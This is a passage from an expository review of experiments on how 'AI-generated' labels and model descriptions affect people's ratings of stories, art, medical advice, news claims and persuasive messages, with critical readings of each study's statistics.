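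Disclosure in that experiment also tended to make readers disagree more about the same text, and it could significantly reduce the share of top-ranked texts that contained AI-generated content. A small average penalty can have a large effect at the top of a ranking. If a competition shortlists the top 10% of entries, lowering an entry's expected score by 0.24 standard deviations cuts its chance of being shortlisted from 10% to about 6%.

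### Choosing between two labelled texts

Labels had a much larger effect in Zhu and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, where raters compared two texts. The tasks were to rephrase the introduction of a Wikipedia article, summarise a news story, and argue for a position. For each task the researchers took 200 human-written texts and paired each one with a version by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models, which made 600 pairs. Three workers from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk judged each pair in each condition. These are the percentages of choices that went to the text a human had really written:

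| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The abstract reports a preference for human-labelled text "by a preference score of over 30%", which is a relative increase. Three raters judged each pair of texts, and each gave one point to the text they chose. Across the 600 pairs, the human-written rephrasings averaged 1.46 points out of 3 (48.8%) without labels and 1.94 (64.8%) with true labels. That is a rise of 16 percentage points, or 33% of the unlabelled score. For the argument task, the paper's text gives an increase of 26.1%, but the percentages in its table imply 30.3%.

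The difference between true and swapped labels is 33 points for rephrasing, 37 for summaries and 32 for arguments. Haverals and Martin found a smaller difference of 13.7 points for literary style.

Percentages of choices are hard to set beside differences in ratings, because a slight push can decide many choices between two texts that seem about equally good. A standard model of paired choices allows a rough conversion. It assumes that the impression each text makes varies from one judgement to the next, and that the reviewer picks the text with the stronger impression. If *S* is the share of choices that go to the AI's text under swapped labels and *T* its share under true labels, the advantage of a human label over an AI label, in standard deviations of that impression, is

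[*z*(*S*) − *z*(*T*)] / √2.

This gives about 0.25 for the Queneau experiment, close to the 0.24 in Raj and colleagues' ratings, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the three tasks in Zhu and colleagues' study. The match is only approximate, because ratings also vary with how generously each person marks.

It is unclear why these raters relied so heavily on the labels. They saw both labels side by side, which invites comparison, but that was also true in the Queneau experiment. The raters needed an approval rate of only 80% on earlier jobs, and some may have used the label as a quick way to decide. Zhu and colleagues suspect "human ego", an unwillingness to concede creative superiority to machines, but they didn't test this.

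They also report that raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels. That holds for rephrasing and arguments, where about half of the guesses were right. For summaries, 56.9% of 1,800 guesses were right, which is more than chance would plausibly produce. Some of those raters may have known or suspected which summary was the AI's, but as a group they still chose it more often than the human one when neither had a label.

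Labels made much less difference when people judged answers to everyday questions. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what role therapy plays in treating anxiety. Four chatbots answered them, and 846 people chose between a human answer and an AI answer to some of the questions. Participants mostly chose the AI answer, whether or not they could see who had written it. The AI answers were longer on average, which may have helped them.

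Seeing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, or two to three percentage points in probability. The evidence for even this small shift is weak, because the researchers calculated its standard error by grouping participants by gender, which is unreliable with so few groups. Treating all 3,206 choices as independent would favour the finding, since each person made several, but the standard error would still be at least 0.07 instead of the reported 0.051. The estimated coefficient of 0.109 would then not be statistically significant. The same problem affects the paper's finding that only men responded to the labels.

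### Medical advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a penalty similar in size to the one for fiction. They wrote four short exchanges set on a digital health platform, in which someone asked about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or reflux disease and received an answer. Each participant read all four under the same label, which attributed the answers to a physician, an AI, or both. The first experiment had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 who were representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

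In the first experiment, people rated answers attributed to a physician as more reliable (*d* = 0.28) and more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) than answers attributed to an AI. They rated answers attributed to both no higher than those attributed to the AI alone. The joint label was the accurate one, since ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had checked the edited text. The second experiment had the same pattern of results, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought an AI had been involved (*d* of at least 0.31).

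The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI label does not make everything about an answer seem worse. The result also fits the principle that a label matters most where checking is hardest. Readers can see whether an explanation is clear, but most of them can't check whether advice about reflux disease is correct. For them, a doctor's licence is some evidence of reliability, so a lower rating for the AI is biased only to the extent that it exceeds what the real difference in reliability justifies.

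That defence of the reviewers is limited, because empathy shows at least partly in an answer's wording, and the wording was identical. Reis and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians who did not know the source preferred a language model's answers to other physicians' answers for both quality and empathy.

Participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and about 19% did so in both the physician and AI groups. Raj and colleagues likewise found that labels had no significant effect on whether readers gave up a ten-cent bonus to read another text by the same kind of author. Labels could still affect behaviour as well as opinions, because the margin of error on the difference in link-saving was about five percentage points, and someone may save a link to an AI tool out of curiosity without trusting its advice.

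### Pooling two decades of studies

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 172 studies in 72 articles, covering 76,142 participants. Many of the studies supplied several effect sizes. The average effect was *d* = −0.21, where a negative number means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so the average is almost certainly negative.

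The average effect is a poor guide to any one setting, however, because the true effects vary between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, people would favour the AI in about a third of settings.

The average also covers much more than labelled outputs. In this literature, participants often judge the AI itself, or decide whether to accept its recommendation, instead of rating something it produced. Almost half of the effects concern "algorithms", for example in finance or management, and 13 concern robots, which had the most negative average (−0.83). The studies appeared between 2002 and 2023, so they include little research on modern chatbots.

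Zehnle and colleagues' online repository gives the averages by period, and separately for cognitive responses (judgements of competence or performance), affective responses (feelings) and behavioural responses (choices and intended or actual use).

| Period | All responses | Cognitive | Affective | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
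| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The cognitive average since 2020 is indistinguishable from zero, though its margin of error of about 0.14 leaves room for a small penalty. Each period contains different studies, with possibly different people and tasks, so the table does not establish that people have stopped thinking less of AI's abilities, even if they still like it less. The first two rows also contain only 43 effects in total. Creative writing does not fit the pattern, since Raj and colleagues found a penalty up to June 2024 that affected ratings of quality about as much as ratings of enjoyment.

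The average effect was −0.38 in experiments where the same people responded to both AI and human sources, and −0.19 in those where each person saw only one. A contrast effect could explain the difference, although the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. The result suggests that a reviewer who scores labelled human and AI work in one sitting will be more affected by the labels than one who sees only AI work.

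*Not all AI is created equal* argues that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that more realistic studies find smaller effects. Apart from the result on seeing both sources, the individual comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.16 when participants' answers had real consequences for them and −0.22 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Field studies averaged −0.25, slightly more negative than the −0.21 in other studies.

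The average effect also varied with the expertise of the human alternative, which matters for anyone choosing a human baseline. It was −0.27 when AI was compared with a human expert, as in about four-fifths of the effects, and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. Part of what looks like dislike of AI may therefore be respect for expertise, which could also explain some of the penalty for medical advice. It cannot explain the results for creative writing, where the supposed human author was usually another study participant.

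A second large review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, with an average *d* of −0.50. The review also found that people responded more favourably to AI when each participant saw only one source. But it reports that people respond better to robots than to intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the opposite, so neither result is settled.

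### Visual art

Reviewers also mark down pictures labelled as made by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". De Rooij (2025) pooled studies of this kind in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* and grouped their results by the part of the experience they measured.

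The average penalty was small for what viewers perceive in a picture, such as its colours, though this estimate rested on only 16 effect sizes from six studies. It was also small for emotion and liking (94 effect sizes). It was moderate for knowledge and meaning, which covers what viewers take a work to express or convey (49 effect sizes). This moderate penalty doesn't contradict the near-zero cognitive effect in Zehnle and colleagues' table, because people may think an AI is competent at making pictures and still find less meaning in them.

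The size of the penalty varied with viewers' age, the style of art, the source of the images and the setting in which people saw them. These factors left considerable variation unexplained, and de Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a general feature of how people respond to art. The link with age may reflect a difference between generations, or people's views could change as they get older.

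### Authenticity, effort and expected quality

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to lower perceived authenticity. They asked many of their participants how authentic the text seemed, then used mediation analysis to separate the part of the label's effect that operates through perceived authenticity from the rest. They calculated that part by multiplying the label's effect on perceived authenticity by the strength of the link between authenticity and the rating. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327 across eight experiments combined, of which −0.292 operated through authenticity. The remaining −0.034 was indistinguishable from zero.

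That seems to account for nearly the whole penalty, but other impressions account for it almost as well. In the experiment with first- and third-person stories, the AI label lowered the creativity rating of third-person stories by 0.20 points. The data that Raj and colleagues published allow the same calculation for several impressions:

| Impression | Label's effect on it | Link with creativity rating | Part through this impression | Remainder |
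|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | −0.44 | 0.52 | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Emotional response | −0.39 | 0.45 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.36 | 0.45 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Effort | −1.23 | 0.46 | −0.56 | +0.36 |

Each of the three impressions accounts for almost all of the label's effect on ratings, as one would expect if all of them partly measured how much the reader liked the story. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity because it gave this result in every experiment that measured it, and because its link with ratings remained after they controlled for the other impressions. These are reasonable grounds for treating it as the leading candidate. But the experimenters assigned only the labels at random, so readers may have called a story inauthentic because they disliked it.

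*Beauty Is Human* (2026) offers evidence that liking a work can shape beliefs about its origin. People who saw art without labels tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whatever the real source, and this was just as true of those who said they looked for technical errors. If viewers infer human authorship from their enjoyment, they may infer authenticity from it too. A better test would vary authenticity separately from the label, for instance by telling some readers that a story drew on its human author's life and others that the same author had invented it to order.

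The label has its largest effect on how much effort people think a story took. Participants thought an AI-labelled story had taken far less effort, by 1.23 points. One simple explanation is that readers value work more when someone has laboured over it, so they mark down a text that a machine produced in seconds. Todasco and Cesare found that people who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even among those who saw the AI label.

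But if the link between effort and creativity were causal, the label should have lowered the rating by 0.56 points, and it lowered it by only 0.20. Something would have to add back the other 0.36 points, perhaps admiration that a machine could write so well with so little work. It is also possible that effort influences ratings less than the correlation suggests, because people assume more effort went into stories they already like.

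A third explanation is that people expect AI work to be worse and rely on that expectation when judging whatever they have not checked. Zehnle and colleagues' data give this some support. The average effect was −0.53 when participants had reason to think the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they thought the two equal, and −0.11 when they thought the AI better. Expectations clearly matter, but they do not seem to explain the whole penalty, since some of it remained when performance was supposedly equal. Readers also still marked down a story by AI after an article about its impressive emotional capabilities, though this result is not decisive, because someone can accept that AI is good at recognising emotions and still expect it to write dull fiction.

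These explanations probably apply to different kinds of work. Expected quality is most plausible for medical advice, where readers can't easily check the content and the label affected ratings of reliability but not clarity. Authenticity is more plausible for stories and art, where the penalty appeared even when the human author was unknown and was largest for ratings of meaning. Neither explains why a label changed which paragraph Zhu and colleagues' raters found more readable, since they could compare the two paragraphs directly and authenticity matters little in an encyclopedia introduction.

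### When origin is part of what people value

Calling the penalty a bias assumes that a work's origin is irrelevant to its worth, which is disputable for creative work. Michigan Ross quotes the researchers as finding that people view machines' creative works as "relatively inauthentic and therefore less worthy of their appreciation". Many people would find that view reasonable. A poem about regret can matter to a reader because someone felt regret, just as a letter from a friend would lose much of its value if a company had sent it. The same words may also be a greater achievement for one author than for another.

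Whether a lower rating under an AI label is a bias depends on what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer asked how much they enjoyed a poem can accurately give a lower rating under the label, because they may have enjoyed it less. But the author's identity has no bearing on which of two summaries is clearer. "How good is this story?" falls between these questions, and people may reasonably understand it in different ways. Raj and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of judgement by asking some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. The penalty was much the same in both groups. Readers judging objective quality and coherence had no good reason to consider the author's identity, so at least some of the penalty in that group looks like a bias.

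The experiments on narration offer some evidence that readers also care about origin for the reason the reply gives. A first-person text reads as somebody's own experience, so it should matter more if no person is behind it. For poems in the first person, the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.41 points, compared with 0.04 in the third person. For stories the figures were 0.43 and 0.24. The difference was statistically significant for poems (*p* = 0.038) and just missed significance for stories (*p* = 0.060). The label lowered quality ratings for stories by about 0.2 points in either person. Enjoyment was only one of three ratings in each experiment, so the difference in enjoyment could still be due to chance. If it holds up, the label would make people think less of a text's quality in general and would further reduce their enjoyment of first-person texts.

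## Do AI labels help people tell true content from false?

Lower ratings for labelled work do not show whether labels make people better judges. With news and health advice, it matters most that people believe true claims and reject false ones. The EU and China have passed rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope of protecting people from misinformation. A label could do this by prompting people to check a claim more carefully, which would improve their discrimination. It could also make them more sceptical of all labelled content, true or false, which would change only their criterion.

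### True and false health posts

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the social media platform Weibo, using articles from a Chinese site that debunks rumours. Four true posts retold the scientific argument of an article, and four false ones presented a rumour as popular science. The survey software decided at random whether each post carried a red notice warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

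Lin and Zhang expected the label to make false posts less credible and true posts more credible. It did the opposite. These are the average ratings implied by their statistical model, expressed as differences from the average for true posts with a label:

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without labels, participants rated true posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71, an interaction of 0.92 points (*p* < 0.001). As a result, participants rated labelled true and false posts about equally credible.

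Lin and Zhang suggest that people process a labelled post in two stages. In their account, the label first makes people think of machines as objective, so they check the post less and accept false claims. People with enough motivation then consider how well the post explains its subject, and they rate true posts lower because they think of AI as competent but cold. This does not explain why the second stage would lower ratings of true posts more than those of false posts, which were also written as explanations. The account also implies that people who care more about a topic respond differently to the label, but participants' involvement with the topic made no significant difference in three of four tests. In the fourth, belief in false posts rose more among more involved people, contrary to what Lin and Zhang predicted.

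A simpler explanation is that people judged labelled posts mainly by the label. This would explain why labelled posts received similar ratings whether they were true or false. It also fits some of the results on attitudes. For the food posts, the label raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI and by 0.69 among those with relatively negative views. It lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 in the second. People with more negative views of AI therefore gave lower ratings to labelled posts of both kinds. For the disease posts, however, attitudes made a significant difference only to ratings of true posts.

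Lin and Zhang's choice of posts made it more likely that labels would lower credibility ratings for true posts and raise them for false ones. They first tested drafts on 50 people and kept true posts that averaged above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. People could then produce this pattern just by rating every labelled post near the middle of the scale. If the false posts had been as believable as the true ones, the same habit would have lowered ratings for both.

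Eight posts are also too few to establish a general pattern. The label raised the credibility of the false food posts by about 1.05 points on average, but that of the false disease posts by only about 0.4. The published margin of error on the interaction is 0.12 points, which is correct only if the label's effect is the same for every post. If the effect varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the margin would be nearly 0.9, almost as large as the interaction itself. In Nahar and colleagues' study of 32 comments, the AI label barely changed ratings of comments with fallacies, so a label does not always have this effect.

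### Labels on images

A larger experiment varied whether a claim was true separately from whether its image was AI-generated. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people, about half from the US and half from the EU. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI-generated ones, with six true and six false claims in each group. An AI-generated image accompanied the false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, and a human-made image accompanied the false claim that a previously unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

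One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the third group, the label was wrongly added to one in three human-made images and left off one in three AI images. The percentages below are the shares of people who believed each kind of claim. They come from the coefficients of the study's statistical model for a typical participant and post, and are accurate to about a percentage point.

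| Claim and image | No labels | All AI images labelled | A third mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Höltervennhoff and colleagues had proposed three possible effects of labels. People might think harder about every post, think harder only about labelled posts, or simply take a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The results fit the third possibility best. Compared with the unlabelled group, the two groups with labels believed fewer false claims with AI images, but they also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made images. These three differences were statistically significant, while belief in true claims with human-made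 images did not clearly change.

Average discrimination, *d′*, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This is weak evidence that labels made people worse at telling true from false (*p* = 0.046), but an improvement is unlikely. The average criterion did not differ significantly between the groups, because people became stricter about posts with a label and more lenient about those without one. Analysing only the average criterion would have missed these shifts.

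Relying on the label could not have helped people judge the claims in this experiment, because half of the claims with AI images were true. On a platform where AI images mostly accompany false claims, the label would also be evidence that the claim was false. In the group with correct labels, belief in claims with AI images fell by about 5 percentage points when the claims were false and 8 when they were true. With the same response on a real platform, labels would improve people's judgements of these posts only if roughly two-thirds or more of the claims were false.

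How often AI images illustrate true claims probably differs between platforms and topics. Höltervennhoff and colleagues took their posts from fact-checking sites but found too few true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. But fact-checkers concentrate on doubtful claims, so their sites are a poor guide to how many AI images illustrate true ones.

### Why people trust unlabelled posts more

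Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people, many of whom liked the idea of labels. One said that with labels "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Someone who thinks this way may stop questioning unlabelled posts.

Part of that reasoning is sound. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 images on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform labels 300 of them and none of the human-made ones. Of the 700 unlabelled images, 100 are AI-generated, so an unlabelled image has a 14% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 40% for all images. A reader who knows how the system works should therefore conclude that an image without a label is less likely to be AI-generated.

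An image that probably isn't AI-generated is not in itself evidence for the claim beside it. If a quarter of claims are false both beside AI images and beside human-made ones, then a quarter of the claims without a label are false too. A missing label makes a claim more likely to be true only if false claims are more common beside AI images. For example, if half of the claims with AI images were false but only a tenth of those with human-made images, 26% of all claims would be false, compared with 16% of those without a label. Even then, a missing label doesn't help readers tell whether someone has attached a false caption to a genuine photograph.

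Warnings from fact-checkers produce a similar mistake, known as the implied truth effect, in which people assume that a post without a warning has passed a check, though often nobody has checked it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that this effect persists even after researchers explain which posts receive warnings. If AI labels work the same way, a line of explanation on the platform may not be enough to prevent the mistake.

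People may also mistake AI images that escape detection for genuine photographs. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites studies reporting that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. In the third group of the image experiment, where some AI images were correctly labelled and others were missing labels, belief in false claims with AI images was 16%, about the same as with no labels at all. A platform that misses a third of its AI images and wrongly labels a third of its human-made ones might therefore lose most of the protection that correct labels offered.

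The effect of a label also depends on what people think they are comparing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment with identical human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. People trusted a host less when they thought an AI had written the profile, but only if they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. A label may make less difference on a site where people expect everything to be AI-generated.

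### Can credibility fall without any loss of persuasion?

Labels may change what people say about a text without changing its influence on their opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

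Support rose by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, it rose 0.11 points more than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. Disbelief in the label can't explain this, since 94.6% of the AI-label group accepted that an AI had written the message. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

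These intervals suggest that the AI label reduced persuasion only slightly, if at all. The loss could plausibly be up to about 1.7 points of the 9.74-point rise compared with no label, and almost three points compared with the human label. Among people who believed the label, the difference between the AI and human labels was 1.82 points (*p* = 0.063), but that analysis excluded more people from the human-label group. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The study had no group that answered twice without reading a message, so part of the rise may have come from asking the question again.

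Perceived accuracy did fall in a larger experiment at the London School of Economics. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article styled as a BBC News page about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their circumstances. For about half of the participants, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The participants came from a random sample of addresses, unlike those in most label studies, so the results are more likely to hold for the whole population.

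The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (*p* < 0.001) and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy (−0.022 on a five-point scale) or on general concern about misinformation. Perceived accuracy fell by about 0.08 points among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI, compared with 0.24 among the others. Everyone read an article about the same policy, and no version was deliberately false, so the experiment does not show whether the notice helped people recognise errors.

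One possible reason that perceived accuracy fell while support stayed the same is that the effect on support was too small to detect. Suppose thinking an article one point more accurate makes people 0.3 points more supportive of the policy. A fall of 0.163 in perceived accuracy would then lower support by only about 0.05 points, well within the study's margin of error of about 0.09. Small effects on credibility will usually produce even smaller effects on opinion, which a study designed to detect changes in credibility may miss.

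Readers can also judge an argument without trusting its author. They may accept, for example, that student athletes deserve a share of the money they bring in, but few can check for themselves whether a mob stormed a hospital. This may help explain why labels changed belief in news claims but not support for policies. The explanation is only partial, because Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements in its arguments, and readers could not easily check those either.

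Wang and colleagues suggest instead that support for a policy reflects settled political views, which one article is unlikely to change. That is plausible for basic income, but their participants stated their support only once, after reading. If the article changed few minds, the notice had little persuasion to reduce. Settled views cannot explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues, who chose policies because most people had weak opinions on them, and found that the messages changed those opinions.

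The two experiments also produced conflicting results on perceived accuracy. One possible reason is that "expert AI model" suggests competence, while "generated by ChatGPT" names a product that some readers may distrust.

### "AI-generated" and "misleading" are different messages

A label can describe how an image was made or warn that it may deceive people. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said whether they would share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

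In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. Only the difference between "manipulated" and "AI-generated" was statistically significant. The second experiment used labels with more closely matched wording. The published results imply that telling people the image was AI-generated lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, and telling them it could mislead people lowered it by about 0.21. A label with both statements lowered it by 0.34.

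People therefore seem to treat "AI-generated" as a warning about truth, even though the label is only about how the image was made. In the second experiment, participants said that "AI-generated" helped them judge whether content was true more than "misleading" did. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so treating the label as a warning always led to a better answer. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested true claims with AI images, such as a correct report that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series, where "AI-generated" is an accurate label but "misleading" is not. They found that treating the label as a warning makes judgements worse in such cases.

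The wording had a clearer effect on whether people said they would share the post. "AI-generated" did not significantly change willingness to share in either experiment, while the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people engage with posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment. Someone may be happy to share a striking picture they know is artificial, but less willing to share one that fact-checkers have called false.

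The two kinds of label also require different evidence. A platform can often attach "AI-generated" automatically by reading information that the image generator stored in the file. Someone has to check a post's claim before labelling it misleading, which makes that label a prior verdict as well as a description. A correct verdict gives readers good reason to believe the claim less, but a wrong one can damage trust in accurate information. Research cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found such damage when someone maliciously attached misinformation warnings to authentic content.

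## Do model names and developers' claims change ratings?

Reviewers often know more about an answer than that it is AI-generated, such as which model wrote it, how that model ranks against its rivals or what its developer promises. There is good evidence that such information changes what people expect of a model. There is weaker evidence that it still changes their ratings after they have used the model, and very little evidence on the effect of a model's name alone.

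### Sham AI and raised expectations

Research on these expectations borrows from medicine, where some patients feel better after taking a sugar pill because they believe it is a drug. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar effect in software. They asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, either by analysing their webcam image or by tracking their errors. There was no AI, and everyone's puzzles were equally difficult.

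In the first experiment, with 369 people, both descriptions raised participants' expectations of how well they would do. In the second, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam system and rated their own performance higher when they thought it was helping. Error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this does not show that the expectations helped, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a high score.

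Drug trials account for placebo effects by giving the control group a sham treatment. Kosch and colleagues argue that researchers should test new software the same way, by comparing it with a fake version that participants believe is real. They searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies with such a control.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether a discouraging description of an AI lowers expectations, as would be expected if a flattering one raises them. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on the participants' fingers supposedly let an AI measure their stress and adapt the task. The researchers told about half of the participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the others that it had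 done the opposite, and that it was unreliable and risky.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it, and an online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Participants also did better on average when they thought the AI was on, and a statistical model of their reaction times suggested that they took in information faster. The negative description may have failed to lower expectations because people did not believe anyone would ask them to use an AI that made them worse at a task.

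Descriptions of a chatbot's motives can also affect how users rate it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn and colleagues told users that a chatbot was caring, manipulative or neutral, and found that such beliefs could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These users held their own conversations, so some of the effect may have come from what they wrote. For example, someone who expects a caring chatbot may confide in it and get warmer replies.

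More recent research has used the output of working language models instead of sham systems. Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, used short statements to raise or lower people's expectations before they judged suggestions of equal quality. Higher expectations led to better ratings, and the distortion was larger when expectations were further from actual performance. Judging suggestions is closer to a reviewer's job than solving puzzles with a sham assistant, but the participants did not work with a model themselves.

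### Overselling and underselling working models

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, use a real model after reading a true or false description of it. The study included three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). They used public rankings to class the models in each family as weakest, middle and strongest.

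Before each participant used a model, Morabito and colleagues showed them a page with its supposed name, release year and knowledge cutoff. The page also gave scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of the developer's other models. The reasoning and creativity scores came from real leaderboard positions. The researchers paired every model with every description from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5. Nine people took part in each of the 18 combinations.

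Participants then spent at least five minutes working with the model on each of three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases. For the letters BLMPF, one high-scoring entry was "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" and one low-scoring entry was "Boat Lamp Milk Pen Flower". The best entry in each task earned $10.

Participants rated the model twice, once before the tasks and once after them. One questionnaire covered usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and the other covered perceived intelligence on a seven-point scale. These were the average ratings before use:

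| Group | Models they used | Models they read about | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 weakest, 18 middle | 18 middle, 36 strongest | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurately informed | 18 of each | 18 of each | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 18 middle, 36 strongest | 36 weakest, 18 middle | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group rated the model higher than the undersold group did for usefulness (*d* = 0.43) and intelligence (*d* = 0.66). Most of the difference in intelligence ratings came from underselling. Undersold participants rated the model 0.54 points lower than accurately informed participants did (*p* = 0.007), while oversold participants rated it only 0.13 points higher (*p* = 0.53). The modest description lowered expectations, unlike the warning in Kloft and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people readily believe that a model is old and has low scores.

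These averages understate the effect of the descriptions, because each of the three groups included people who read about the middle model. If each step up in the description raises ratings by the same amount, the gap between people who read about the strongest model and those who read about the weakest would be one and a half times as large, or about one point on the seven-point intelligence scale.

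According to the paper, participants filled in the first questionnaires before they saw the page about the model. If so, the description can't have caused the difference. But this order is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the questions were about "this chatbot" and chance would produce such a large difference in intelligence ratings only about once in a thousand experiments.

### Do the expectations survive use?

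Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. Oversold participants lowered their ratings, undersold participants raised theirs, and accurately informed participants lowered theirs slightly. However, the paper does not give the groups' average ratings after use or a test of whether they still differed.

It does show that people given a more flattering description of the same model revised their ratings further downwards. That pattern would also appear if the description had no lasting effect. Suppose two people use the same model and both rate its intelligence at 5 afterwards. One read a flattering description and started at 6, and the other read a modest one and started at 4. Their ratings changed by −1 and +1, even though they ended up agreeing. To find out whether the description still mattered, researchers would have to compare the final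 ratings of people who had used the same model.

The oversold and undersold groups used different models, so comparing the final ratings of the two whole groups would not be enough to test for a lasting effect. Two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and none had the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. Higher ratings from the oversold group, despite its worse models, would be good evidence of a lasting effect, but lower ratings could be due to the models.

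A lasting gap would spoil a survey meant to compare models, just as knowing the names spoiled the comparison of models A and B. But it need not always be a bias, because participants had good reason to expect more from GPT-5 than from GPT-3.5, and about 15 minutes with a model is limited evidence of its quality.

### Expectations met and quality of work

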